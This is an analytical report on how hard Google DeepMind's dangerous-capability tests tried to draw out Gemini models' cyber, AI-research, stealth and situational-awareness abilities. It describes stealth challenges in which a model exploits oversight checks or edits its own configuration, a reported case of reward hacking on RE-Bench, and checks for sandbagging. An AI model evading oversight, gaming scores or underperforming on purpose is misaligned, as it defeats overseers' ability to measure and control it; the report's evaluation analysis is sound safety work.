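# Did Google DeepMind's dangerous-capability tests try hard enough to show what its models can do?

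## Why a dangerous-capability score is a lower bound

Google DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory, builds the Gemini family of AI models. Before it releases a new frontier model, meaning one near the limit of what AI can currently do, it runs dangerous-capability tests, which measure whether the model could help someone carry out a cyberattack, build a biological weapon or cause comparable harm. Other large developers run similar tests, and the results influence which safeguards a company puts on a model and whether it releases the model. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, or that it has the ability but the testers didn't bring it out because they gave the model poor tools, few tries or clumsy instructions.

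### The rules behind the tests

Google DeepMind tests its models under a published policy, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). The policy has had four versions, which the company dates from May 2024 (version 1.0) to 17 April 2026 (version 3.1). Such policies are now common among large developers, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have one.

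The Framework centres on Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), the levels of ability at which a model, without safeguards, may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind defines CCLs for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and machine-learning research. The last is included because a model able to speed up AI development could weaken society's overall ability to manage AI risks. Version 3.1 added Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), which are lower and cover significant but less than severe harm. The company also sets alert thresholds for the CCLs. These are test results set below a CCL, with a safety margin, to give warning before a model reaches it.

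If the assessment finds that a model has reached no CCL or TCL, Google DeepMind deems its risk acceptable for further development and deployment, reasoning that the model "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to serious harm. The assessment can also draw on expert opinion, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, but the company describes its tests as central. The rule therefore works only if a low score is good evidence that the model lacks the ability.

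### Elicitation and its four levers

Elicitation is the work testers do to get a model to show its full ability. A language model takes in and produces text, and how much of a hard task it can finish depends heavily on what testers build around it and how long they let it run. Testers have four main ways to elicit more of a model's ability.

Scaffolding is the software around a model that lets it act in steps, use tools and see the results. In a hacking exercise, the scaffold might provide a command line, a debugger and a place to keep notes. Without a scaffold, the model has to guess what each command would have returned. Prompting is the wording of the instructions and any worked examples, hints or background that testers give the model.

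The sampling budget is how much testers let a model try at a task. It includes the attempt budget (the number of independent tries), the step limit (the number of actions allowed in each try) and the inference compute (the computing the model uses while answering). Testers often measure inference compute in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a narrower set of examples. Testers can use it to make a model better at one kind of task or to remove its trained habit of refusing dangerous requests. Unlike a new prompt or scaffold, fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it behaves. Only people who have the weights, or who have the developer's permission to train the model, can fine-tune it.

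### What a success proves and what a failure leaves open

Let S(e) be the score that testers observe at effort e, and let C be the best score that any effort could get from the same model. The elicitation gap, C − S(e), is the part of the model's ability that the test missed. Because no effort can get a score above C, S(e) is a lower bound on C.

Suppose the developer has set a threshold T. If S(e) reaches T, then C does too. If S(e) falls short of T, C may lie on either side. To conclude that the model is below the threshold, the testers also need evidence that the elicitation gap is smaller than T − S(e). Because nobody observes C, that evidence can't come from the score alone. It could come from a record of how much harder the testers tried and how little the score changed.

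Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, press the point hardest. They hold that testers have no principled way to tell whether they have drawn out everything a model can do, because more training, a better scaffold or a new way of interacting with it might turn yesterday's failure into a success. They also add a caution about successes. A model that answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions will probably do about as well on other questions from that set, but real attacks do not come from a standard set, and performance there may be much higher than in the test. (A success also has to be genuine: a leaked answer or a lucky guess proves nothing.)

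An invented example shows how much effort alone can change a score. A test has ten hacking challenges, and the developer sets the alert threshold at six solved. With plain instructions and no tools, the model solves the two easiest. With a scaffold, it still solves those two every time and has a 30% chance per attempt on each of six harder challenges. With one attempt at each, it solves an average of 2 + 6 × 0.3 = 3.8 challenges. If it gets ten independent attempts at each and one success is enough, its chance on each of the six rises to 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%, and the average rises to 7.8. After fine-tuning on similar exercises, it solves all six every time, as well as one of the last two. Suppose no method would ever enable it to solve the tenth, so C is 9.

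| Effort spent on the same model | Average solved, S(e) | Gap, C − S(e) | Threshold of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instructions, one attempt | 2.0 | 7.0 | Not reached |
| Scaffold, one attempt | 3.8 | 5.2 | Not reached |
| Scaffold, ten attempts | 7.8 | 1.2 | Reached |
| Scaffold, ten attempts, fine-tuning | 9.0 | 0 | Reached |

Whether a model crosses the threshold depends on a rather arbitrary choice of how many attempts to allow. The average is 5.9 with three attempts and 6.6 with four, so a tester who allows a fourth attempt reports a model above the threshold instead of below it.

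Changing how a model is tested can raise its score several-fold. Barnett and Thiergart cite a benchmark on which OpenAI's model GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a class of software flaws called buffer overflows. With a new scaffold from a project called Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. According to *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Google DeepMind reported a score of about 0.15 on its one test of AI research ability, then recalculated it with multiple attempts and got about 0.72.

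### Whose effort the testers have to match

Testers cannot be sure of reaching C, and for misuse they may not have to. An attacker who misuses a model also puts in a finite effort, a, and gets S(a) out of it. If the testers' effort is at least as productive as the attacker's, so that S(e) ≥ S(a), and S(e) is below the threshold, then S(a) is below it too, however far S(e) is from C. Whether elicitation is sufficient therefore depends on which attacker the testers are compared with.

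Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* calls this approach "human-bounding elicitation". A red team, a group that plays the attacker, has to be at least as dangerous as the real adversary it stands in for, which depends on how the two compare in labour and skill. In the essay's example, a red team of 100 full-time contractors probably has more of both than the lone terrorists it represents.

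How demanding the comparison is depends on the attacker:

- An ordinary user types requests into a chat product. Testers with a modest scaffold and a few attempts will usually outdo this person, and in the invented example even the score of 3.8 would overstate what the user could get.
- A skilled attacker working through the API, the interface that lets outside software call the model, can write a scaffold, run thousands of attempts and keep whatever works. This person cannot normally alter the weights, except where the developer sells fine-tuning as a service. Testers who stop at one attempt have not matched such an attacker.
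- A thief of the weights can do everything the testers can, including training away refusals. Barnett and Thiergart note that open or leaked weights put attackers on essentially the same footing as evaluators, and they doubt that evaluators could match a nation-state in any case.
- Later users inherit better tools. The model stays as it was on the day of the test, while scaffolds and training methods improve around it.

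That last case is hard to test because no red team can represent people who will use methods not yet invented. Redwood Research accepts that a developer probably cannot build a red team that represents the whole machine-learning research community, and recommends repeating the tests as methods advance. Retesting is a remedy only while the developer controls the weights, because a model cannot be withdrawn once they are public or stolen.

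Redwood Research treats elicitation as a way to put an upper bound on what a model will do, but Barnett and Thiergart say tests cannot provide one. The two positions are closer on misuse, because Barnett and Thiergart grant that testers could in principle bound what human attackers will extract, if the testers are better at extraction than the attackers. However, they think it "extremely likely" that current evaluations miss important routes to harm or fail to draw out what the models can do. Checking this empirical claim requires looking at how much effort particular testers spent.

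The argument changes for harm that a model might cause by acting on its own. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a misaligned system, one pursuing aims its developers did not intend, might use abilities that no human tester had brought out. In that case, the standard of comparison is no longer a human attacker and moves back towards C.

### What Google DeepMind and OpenAI commit themselves to

In version 3.1, Google DeepMind's account of its tests covers elicitation in one sentence. The company seeks to apply "appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations" so that it assesses the systems people will probably build with the model. Those systems are the right thing to test, since an attacker uses a model together with its tools. The sentence mentions scaffolding and inference compute by name but leaves fine-tuning to the "other augmentations". It does not specify how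 many attempts or how much compute to use, and its standard is the set of threat scenarios that the company has identified. Elsewhere in the document, Google DeepMind defines misuse to include the use of exfiltrated (stolen) models, so by its own definition the attackers its tests should match include some who can fine-tune.

It is also hard to hold a company to the word "appropriate". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined twelve companies' policies before version 3.1 came out and found that most attach phrases like "as appropriate" to significant decisions, which leaves outsiders little to check. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* reaches a similar conclusion about version 3.1 itself, finding that it is an improvement overall but still relies on internal judgment.

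In a note on the Framework's CCLs for machine-learning research, Google DeepMind concedes that other actors "may put significantly more effort into eliciting capabilities" than it puts into assessing risk, and concludes that evaluations have to be conservative. In the terms used above, S(a) may exceed S(e). The note makes an exception for machine-learning research, where Google DeepMind does not expect anyone to try much harder than it does itself. For those CCLs, it may also look at how much its models are speeding up its own work. The exception is reasonable because a frontier laboratory has a strong commercial motive to get the most research out of its models. It has no such motive to become good at making weapons, so the concession applies fully to the biological and cyber tests.

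OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, is more explicit in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a policy that it later promised to revise (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). It regards any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use and misuse. Its tests should approximate the high end of what threat actors would extract, using the strongest system settings, the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that almost never refuses. The effort should also depend on how much access outsiders will have to the model, so OpenAI would fine-tune a model in testing if it planned to release the weights.

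A critic replied in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that evaluations do give a lower bound, "but the whole point is to upper-bound capabilities". The criticism is fair, because a developer that clears a model for release is relying on some upper bound, and acknowledging that the test result is a lower bound does not provide one. OpenAI responds by allowing for the uncertainty in its assessments and revisiting them as techniques improve, but it does not say how large the allowance should be.

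### The opposite error

Testers can also try too hard. If they fine-tune a model that attackers will reach only through an API, or spend more than any plausible criminal could, S(e) may be well above S(a), and the test will then exaggerate the danger. Some methods may also be unrealistic for particular crimes. A tester can make ten attempts at a hacking exercise with little computing, but a real intruder's first failure may set off an alarm, and a would-be poisoner cannot easily tell which of ten recipes works. A false alarm can lead to safeguards that block legitimate biologists and security researchers, or delay a useful model.

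Barnett and Thiergart observe that as long as models do not greatly exceed human ability, sophisticated attackers might find it easier to pursue their goals directly than to spend resources eliciting a model's full capabilities. They expect this to change once a model offers new abilities or large savings, which could include a model below human level that makes attacks possible at a scale no group could staff with people.

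A high score after strong elicitation can also mislead, because the test may be easier than the crime it stands in for. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* gives an example in which a score jumps from 5% to 100%, but notes that the model did not in fact have dangerous cyber capabilities. Neither score was a good basis for judging whether the model was dangerous. The same critique still defends allowing many attempts, because people using a model in earnest often get many tries or can easily pick out the best of several answers.

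## What Google DeepMind has disclosed about its test effort, from Gemini 1.0 to Gemini 4

Information about how hard Google DeepMind tried in its tests is spread across research papers, safety reports and model cards, the short documents that the company publishes with its models. Some releases come with much more detail than others. Most of the figures below come from an appendix to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which gives the settings of the cyber tests for that model and several earlier ones.

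### Gemini 1.0 to Gemini 2.5

In March 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published dangerous-capability tests of Gemini 1.0. They gave the model a scaffold that let it use a command line and a web browser, then set it tasks that included hacking exercises. The cyber tests came in three suites. Two were made up of capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden string. Google DeepMind wrote 13 of these challenges itself and took another 13 from the hacking-practice site Hack The Box. The third suite had three tests of whether a model can spot vulnerabilities in code. These counts are from *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of developers' disclosures by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group concerned with AI risk.

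The researchers did not think this set-up got the most out of Gemini 1.0. They left better scaffolds, more tools and task-specific fine-tuning to later work, so the scores came from a fairly modest effort.

Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro but had not published a model card for it by 9 April 2025, although a company spokesperson said that testing had taken place before release. Google DeepMind later published results for cyber, machine-learning research and deceptive alignment. *Model cards*, the company's dated index, lists the card's latest update as 27 June 2025.

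Other developers were no more consistent at the time. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) shows that one developer reported 12 attempts at each hacking challenge but often only one at self-improvement tasks, while others had reported no tests at all. The institute found minimal detail and no numbers on cyberattacks in Meta's card for its Llama 4 models. Google DeepMind's later disclosures on Gemini 3 Pro are considerably better than that, and their gaps are easier to see because the company published so much else.

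### The key skills benchmark

By November 2025, Google DeepMind had retired all the cyber tests from its earlier model cards except one, the key skills benchmark, because the others added little information. To build the benchmark, Google DeepMind used threat intelligence and expert advice to choose a representative set of cyberattacks, and then worked out which skills an attacker would need to carry them out. It settled on four:

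- Reconnaissance is finding information and applying it to an attack.
- Tool development is designing and writing software for cyber operations.
- Tool usage is operating existing tools to reach routine goals.
- Operational security is staying hidden during and after an operation.

The first version of the benchmark, v1, has 50 challenges, which Google DeepMind developed with an outside partner. Twelve are hard, at a level suited to professional security practitioners. Each challenge tests a single bottleneck in an attack, such as writing an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) for a known vulnerability.

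Google DeepMind expected v1 to become too easy for models and developed a harder set, v2, with the same partner. A v2 challenge simulates a whole attack, in which the model may have to scout a network, exploit a weakness to get in, map the machines inside and exploit a second weakness. Unlike v1, v2 also covers all seven attack patterns that Rodriguez and colleagues proposed in 2025 in the framework behind the benchmark.

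The company ultimately wants to use these scores to help estimate how much cheaper a major cyberattack would become for someone who had the model. To do this, its staff studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the previous 15 years, including ransomware, data theft and state espionage. For each attack, they asked one or two specialists what every phase had cost and estimated how much of it AI could automate.

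### The agent that took the cyber tests

A program Google DeepMind calls a controller managed the agent's work step by step. Before each action, it prompted the model to summarize what it had just observed and check that its approach still made sense. The model then had to make a single tool call, which is a request to run a command, execute a script or use another tool. If the call was malformed, the controller returned the error message and let the model correct it, with up to five attempts before the step failed.

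A model that knows how to break into a machine may still garble the format of a command. Without retries, the test would count that mistake as a lack of hacking ability. The planning prompt similarly guards against misleading failures by models that rush ahead with a bad plan. Google DeepMind doesn't report how much either feature changed the score, or whether the earlier Gemini models ran under the same controller.

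The tools depended on the operating system. On Linux machines, the model could run Python scripts and commands in Bash, a standard Linux command line. On Windows machines, it had PowerShell, the Windows counterpart. Gemini 3 Pro also got three tools that no earlier model had:

- It could run Python on Windows.
- It had a tool for reading long files on Linux.
- It could search the web on both systems.

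The earlier models had no web search in the tests, so they had to rely on what they had learned in training, whereas a real attacker would let them search the web.

Google DeepMind counts a challenge as solved if at least one attempt captures the flag. It made between 10 and 30 attempts per challenge with Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.0 Pro, 200 with 2.5 Flash, 100 with 2.5 Pro and 75 with 3 Pro. Flash is Google's faster, cheaper line of models. With Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which uses more computing on each answer, it made 50 attempts at each hard challenge and between 32 and 46 at the easier ones.

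The company says it raised the number of attempts for newer models to get a clearer signal on tasks where success is rare. It also lists "increased attempt budgets" among Gemini 3 Pro's advantages over earlier generations. Its figures support this only in comparison with the 2.0 models and 2.5 Deep Think. Gemini 3 Pro had three-quarters as many attempts as 2.5 Pro and fewer than half as many as 2.5 Flash, so the number of attempts can't explain why it did better than those two.

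The step limit may be part of the reason. Google DeepMind writes that Gemini 3 Pro had more than the 40 steps per attempt that every other model had, but doesn't give the number. The controller allows one tool call per step, so 40 steps would mean at most 40 calls, though one call can run a whole script. The report also doesn't give a limit on tokens or time per attempt. It doesn't mention whether the testers fine-tuned the model on hacking tasks or used a refusal-free variant, a version of the model trained or configured not to decline dangerous requests.

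### Eleven of 12 on v1, none of 13 on v2

The Gemini 2.5 models had solved six of the 12 hard v1 challenges, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11. It solved two of the 11 using shortcuts that the designers had not intended. Google DeepMind's experts read the transcripts, judged that the shortcuts made the challenges only slightly easier, and concluded that the model could probably have solved both in the intended way. The company counted both as solved, as a precaution.

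Google DeepMind concedes that the changes in tools and budgets rule out "a strict apples-to-apples comparison" between generations. It prioritized measuring its newest model accurately, reasoning that older models are further from the CCLs. That is the right priority for a release decision, which depends on what the new model can do. But the rise from six to 11 therefore reflects both a more capable model and a better-equipped test, and nobody outside the company can tell how much each contributed.

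The report does not include a second run of Gemini 2.5 Pro with the new tools and the longer step limit. Such a run would have separated the effect of those changes from the effect of the newer model. Any increase over the old score would also have directly measured part of an elicitation gap, because the model would have been the same.

On v2, Gemini 3 Pro solved none of the 13 challenges from start to finish. The model's v1 score was above the alert threshold, and Google DeepMind cites the v2 result, which it calls preliminary, as confirmation that the model was still below the CCL. The v2 result also comes with the least information about test effort. The appendix's general notes on the cyber tests list 75 attempts for Gemini 3 Pro but don't specify whether that number applies to v2. The step limit is unknown, and a low one would reduce scores most on long, multi-stage attacks like these.

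The zero also doesn't show how close the model came. A model that completed three of the four stages in every attack would score 0/13, as would one that never got past reconnaissance. But the first would be much more useful to a human attacker who could do the remaining stage themselves.

The v1 score has a related weakness as an estimate of how much work a model would save an attacker. A model that captures the flag once in 75 attempts gets the same credit as one that captures it every time, though the second would save much more. Google DeepMind ran the attempts, so it has the success rates. Publishing them for each hard challenge would take almost no extra work and would make the results far more informative.

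Outside testers also tested Gemini 3 Pro's cyber abilities with their own methods. They found that it worked faster than human baselines on some tasks, such as basic reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), but still had more difficulty with hard tasks. Google DeepMind considered this consistent with its own results. It doesn't name the testers or say how many attempts and steps they allowed the model, so the agreement between the two sets of results adds only a little assurance. If both teams had failed to draw out the model's full abilities, both would have found it weak on hard tasks.

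### Machine-learning research

To test whether a model can do AI research, Google DeepMind uses RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning tasks that Wijk and colleagues published in 2024. Each task takes a human engineer several hours. Google DeepMind uses only five of the tasks because the other two need internet access. The two it left out are fine-tuning the old language model GPT-2 to answer questions and building a scaffold for programming-contest problems in the language Rust.

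For Gemini 3 Pro, the testers used "Modular", a scaffold from the evaluation group METR, with minimal changes. They allowed 32 hours per task, split into 16 two-hour attempts. Four eight-hour attempts would have taken the same total time and might suit a model that makes slow but steady progress. Google DeepMind acknowledges the trade-off between the number of attempts and their length but doesn't report results for any other split.

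The testers ran each task 24 times, then repeatedly drew random samples of 16 runs and took the best score in each sample. This resampling, known as bootstrapping, shows how much the best-of-16 score would vary by luck, and the spread of the results gives a 95% confidence interval. In ordinary bootstrapping, a run can be drawn more than once, so the single best of the 24 runs appears in about half the samples (1 − (23/24)¹⁶ ≈ 0.49), and one exceptional run considerably affects the result.

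On one task, the Scaling Law Experiment, the testers averaged the model's runs instead of taking the best of 16. This is sensible, because taking the best is fair only if the person or model doing the work can tell which run is best, and on this task the model can't see its own scores.

Google DeepMind normalises the scores so that 1 equals the performance of a human-written solution. Gemini 3 Pro did about as well as the 2.5 models on three of the five tasks and roughly twice as well on the other two, the Scaling Law Experiment and Optimize LLM Foundry. Its average was 1.04, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), which appeared three months later. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 1.27 in Deep Think mode.

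Much of that second average may come from Optimize LLM Foundry, where the task is to make a fine-tuning script run faster. The human solution cut the script's running time from 300 seconds to 94, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cut it to 47, for a score twice the human baseline. If the average covers the same five tasks, the other four averaged about 1.1.

Google DeepMind states that 1.27 is still below the alert threshold but does not publish the threshold, so readers can't work out how large an elicitation gap would put the model over it. The threshold must be above 1.27, and so above the level of the human reference solutions. The comparison between the two models is also flawed, because the card gives the 3.1 Pro score in Deep Think mode but doesn't state the mode for 3 Pro. The increase of 0.23 may therefore reflect a better model, more computing per answer or both.

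### Stealth and situational awareness

Google DeepMind also tests for two abilities that a model would need to undermine human control. Stealth is the ability to get around basic oversight, and situational awareness is a model's ability to work out and use relevant details of the setting it runs in. Phuong and colleagues introduced the tests in 2025 and argued that a model would need basic situational awareness and stealth at the level of the best humans to cause severe harm by sabotaging code, research or decisions.

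In a stealth challenge called Strategic Rule Breaking, the model plays a customer-support agent who has to resolve as many tickets as possible while following rules. Breaking the rules saves time, but a separate system occasionally checks for violations and penalises them. To get the highest score, the model has to figure out how the checks work and exploit them. In Max Tokens, a situational-awareness challenge, a configuration file severely limits how much text the model can produce at a time. The task requires longer answers, so the model has to find the limit and edit its own configuration.

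Google DeepMind gave every model 50 attempts at these challenges, except 2.5 Deep Think, for which it reports no number. The scaffold had the model reason and reflect in writing before it acted. For Gemini 3 Pro, the testers used a similar earlier version of the model and expected the final version to perform about the same. The report gives no step limit for these tests.

Gemini 3 Pro solved one of the four stealth challenges and three of the 11 situational-awareness challenges. (One passage of the report refers to five stealth challenges, but the methodology and the result both refer to four.) Google DeepMind doesn't define "solved" for these challenges. In its cyber tests, a challenge counts as solved if the model succeeds once. If that was also the rule for stealth, the model failed all 50 attempts at three of the four challenges, which would be fairly strong evidence that it couldn't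 solve them with that scaffold. If the rule required consistent success, the model might have succeeded several times at some of those three.

On a stealth challenge called Oversight Pattern, Gemini 3 Pro scored much lower than the 2.5 models. It may be worse at that task, or it may have worked poorly with a prompt and scaffold that suited the earlier models. The report doesn't explain the drop. When a newer and generally stronger model scores lower than an older one, testers have reason to try another prompt before accepting the score.

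The next model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, again in Deep Think mode, succeeded almost every time at Max Tokens and two other situational-awareness challenges that no earlier model had solved consistently. Google DeepMind does not report the model's results on them without Deep Think. If the extra thinking made the difference, some of Gemini 3 Pro's failures three months earlier may have been failures of elicitation. Otherwise, the ability grew quickly between two regular rounds of testing. Gemini 3.1 Pro's performance on the remaining challenges was inconsistent, and on stealth it did about as well as Gemini 3 Pro.

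In 2025 Google DeepMind considered its approach to these tests exploratory and did not tie the results to explicit criteria for accepting risk. According to the company, version 3.1 of the Framework now includes a separate Tracked Capability Level for stealth and situational awareness.

### Checks for broken tests

A model can also fail because the test is broken, for example if a server doesn't start, a tool returns an error or the hidden string is missing. Google DeepMind looked for such cases in the Gemini 3 Pro tests by spot-checking a sample of transcripts from every risk domain. Staff read some of the transcripts and used Gemini to decide which deserved attention. For tests where the model acts as an agent, an automated analysis looked for 12 kinds of failure, including hallucinations, problems with tool calls and error messages from the test environment.

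Google DeepMind doesn't report how many transcripts it sampled, how many spurious failures it found or whether it reran the affected attempts. A random fault that spoils one attempt in ten does little harm when the model has 75 attempts, but a permanent fault in the environment makes a challenge impossible however many attempts the model gets. The usual safeguard is to show that somebody can solve the challenge. In the report, Google DeepMind doesn't mention any person or model having solved the 13 v2 challenges. Such evidence would have made the score of zero easier to interpret.

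One transcript in the report contains a small fault of this kind. In a stealth challenge called Cover Your Tracks, the model was told it was six in the morning, but an email it had just sent was timestamped eight o'clock. The model guessed that this might be an artefact of the simulation and continued. The error probably did not harm the result, though it gave the model a hint that it was in a test. Google DeepMind looked for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, and found none.

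Faults can also raise scores, as with the two shortcuts on v1. In another example, from RE-Bench, Gemini 3 Pro had little time left and decided to call the scoring tool once more in case it got a higher score by luck. Google DeepMind classes this as reward hacking, which means pursuing the score instead of the work it should measure. Keeping the best of 16 runs also lets some luck of this kind into the result. In a safety test, scores that are too high are less worrying than scores that are too low.

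### Gemini 3.1 Pro and the Flash models

The model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) gives new results but no attempt budgets, step limits or lists of tools. Google DeepMind refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro report for details of the evaluations, without confirming that the settings stayed the same. For cyber, the model card reports an increase over Gemini 3 Pro but gives no score on either version (v1 or v2) of the key skills benchmark. Gemini 3 Pro had already solved 11 of the 12 hard v1 challenges, which left little room for an increase on v1, so a v2 score would have been the natural one to publish.

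The card's one finding about effort comes from cyber tasks, on which Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3.1 Pro with and without Deep Think. After accounting for the extra computing, it found that the model did considerably worse with Deep Think, and it saw no sign of greater ability even at high levels of computing. This is some evidence that the elicitation gap is small, at least when the extra computing goes into more thinking per answer. However, the card doesn't show how much computing the testers used or what the scores were, and the same computing could have gone into longer attempts or more of them.

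Not every later model got a full evaluation. Google DeepMind runs its whole set of early-warning tests when it first releases a new frontier model, and repeats the assessment for later versions if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (May 2026) concluded that 3.5 Flash met neither condition in the areas the Framework covers, and relied on the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The company ran additional cyber tests because earlier Gemini 3 models had reached the alert threshold, but it did not publish the scores or settings.

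Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), the card for the July model, takes the same approach and repeats the conclusion that the model shows no material increase over Gemini 3.1 Pro in those areas. The card's ordinary performance scores make this harder to accept for machine-learning research. On MLE-Bench, a test of machine-learning engineering, 3.6 Flash scored 63.9% and 3.1 Pro scored 42.6%. On DeepSWE, which tests long software-engineering tasks, 3.6 Flash scored 49% and 3.1 Pro scored 12%.

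The conclusion may still be correct, because neither benchmark is RE-Bench and the safety evaluation of 3.1 Pro used Deep Think mode, which the performance table doesn't mention. But a rise of 21 percentage points in machine-learning engineering looks like a good reason to run RE-Bench again, and the card has no RE-Bench score. Google DeepMind did evaluate the next model, 3.7 Flash, under the April 2026 version of the Framework, according to its *Gemini 3.8 Flash*.

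The company's security products suggest how much more a specialised model can do. In July 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced 3.5 Flash Cyber, a security version of 3.5 Flash, and tested it without safety guardrails. In a test built by Google's Big Sleep team, the model looked for critical, well-hidden vulnerabilities in large codebases such as Chrome's and Safari's. With one attempt per task, it did significantly better than the ordinary 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash. On another benchmark, Google DeepMind's security agent CodeMender could call the model up to five times before writing a single report, and its results were competitive with those of much larger models.

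These were product tests and had no bearing on whether a model had reached a CCL. But they show that the same company could get substantially more hacking ability out of the Flash line when it set out to build a security tool. An outside attacker might not be able to do the same, but the ordinary model's score gives little indication of how much such specialisation would add.

### Gemini 4 Argon

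Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) gives elicitation more prominence than the Gemini 3 Pro report did. The overview of the safety tests and the cyber chapter each have a section of about a page on elicitation, whereas the earlier report put the settings in an appendix. The manipulation chapter also has an elicitation section.

For machine-learning research, the new report includes a broader assessment alongside the capability levels. According to this assessment, AI has not significantly accelerated the company's AI research from end to end, but some components are becoming automated while humans remain involved. Evidence from the company's own work depends less on elicitation than benchmark results do. The report also assesses cheating and specification gaming, in which a model satisfies the letter of a task but not its purpose. Such behaviour can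 inflate a test score, as the v1 shortcuts might have done.

### The disclosed settings for Gemini 2.0 to 3.6

The table covers the published test settings from the 2.0 models to 3.6 Flash. "Standard tools" means Bash and Python on Linux and PowerShell on Windows.

| Test and model | Tools and scaffold | Attempts per task | Limit per attempt | Result | Not stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber, 2.0 Flash and 2.0 Pro | Standard tools | 10–30 | 40 steps | No hard-challenge count in the report's text | Whether the 3 Pro controller was used |
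| Cyber, 2.5 Flash | Standard tools | 200 | 40 steps | 6/12 hard v1 for the 2.5 models | Success rate per attempt |
| Cyber, 2.5 Pro | Standard tools | 100 | 40 steps | As above | Score with the tools added for 3 Pro |
| Cyber, 2.5 Deep Think | Standard tools | 50 on hard challenges, 32–46 on others | 40 steps | As above | Computing used per attempt |
| Cyber, 3 Pro | Controller; standard tools plus Python on Windows, long-file reader and web search | 75 | More than 40 steps | 11/12 hard v1; 0/13 v2 | Exact step limit; attempts on v2; stages completed on v2 |
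| Cyber, 3.1 Pro | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Higher than 3 Pro | Any score |
| Cyber, 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Below the CCL | Any score |
| RE-Bench (five tasks), 3 Pro | METR's Modular scaffold | 16, resampled from 24 | 2 hours | 1.04 | Alert threshold; other ways to split the 32 hours |
| RE-Bench, 3.1 Pro with Deep Think | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | 1.27 | Alert threshold; score without Deep Think |
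| Stealth, 3 Pro (earlier version) | Scaffold with written reasoning and reflection | 50 | Not stated | 1/4 | What counts as solved |
| Situational awareness, 3 Pro (earlier version) | Scaffold with written reasoning and reflection | 50 | Not stated | 3/11 | What counts as solved |
| Situational awareness, 3.1 Pro with Deep Think | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Almost 100% on three challenges | Total solved; score without Deep Think |

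## Better tools and prompts: what other teams obtained

To measure an elicitation gap, testers have to give the same model the same task twice and try harder the second time. If they also switch to a newer model, part of any gain may come from the model, and if they switch tasks, the two scores may not be comparable. Several well-known results that seem to show a large gap only partly meet this standard, and the gap usually looks smaller or less certain in a fair comparison.

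### InterCode-CTF: from 24 of 81 to 81 of 85

In 2024, Phuong and colleagues tested Gemini 1.0 on a public hacking benchmark, InterCode-CTF, and on their own challenges. *InterCode* (2023) introduced the benchmark, a set of 100 capture-the-flag challenges from the practice site picoCTF. Each task has an instruction, some files and a hidden flag. The model works in a virtual container, where a destructive command can't harm a real machine.

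Gemini 1.0 solved 24 of 81 tasks, or about 30%. Abramovich and colleagues later solved 72 of 100 with EnIGMA, an agent whose main novelty was its interactive tools, programs that stay open and respond as the model works. In December 2024, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group, solved 81 of 85 without any interactive tools. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024), they compare all three results and conclude that earlier studies had not shown the full extent of the models' abilities.

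The three scores have different denominators. Palisade left out 15 tasks: 12 needed internet resources that were no longer available, two needed the model to see images, and one had a flag that no longer matched its website. EnIGMA's 72 successes may include some of those 15, so on Palisade's 85 tasks its score would be somewhere between 57 and 72, or 67% to 85%. (By Palisade's account, Google DeepMind left out the same 15 and seven more. That would leave 78 tasks, not 81, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.)

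A bigger problem is that Palisade used OpenAI's models, so the rise from 30% to 95% reflects both better elicitation and a change of model. It therefore doesn't measure how much of Gemini 1.0's capability Google DeepMind missed. But Palisade also compared several set-ups while keeping the model fixed, and those runs meet the standard.

### How much of the gain came from effort

Palisade started from the benchmark's original agent, a simple loop in which the model sees the task and recent output and chooses the next command. The loop allowed ten actions per task. It showed the model only its last five commands and their outputs, and cut each output to 500 characters.

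The team read the logs and removed obstacles one at a time. It gave the model its full history and up to 3,500 characters of each output. It raised the turn limit because agents often found the flag but ran out of turns before submitting it. It installed missing programs that the model had tried to use. It also turned on GPT-4o's structured output feature, which makes the model put its commands and flags in the correct format.

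The largest improvement came from a prompting method called ReAct, short for "reasoning and action", in which the model writes a thought before each action. In the final version, the agent also stopped once during the task to write a plan. The table shows the results on the 85 tasks.

| Set-up | Model | Attempts per task | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original loop | GPT-4o | 1 | 26 |
| Original loop | GPT-4 | 1 | 40 |
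| Original loop | o1-preview | 1 | 49 |
| Original loop | GPT-4o | 10 | 43 |
| Original loop | GPT-4 | 10 | 53 |
| Final agent | GPT-4o-mini, with o1-preview writing the plan | 5 | 71 |
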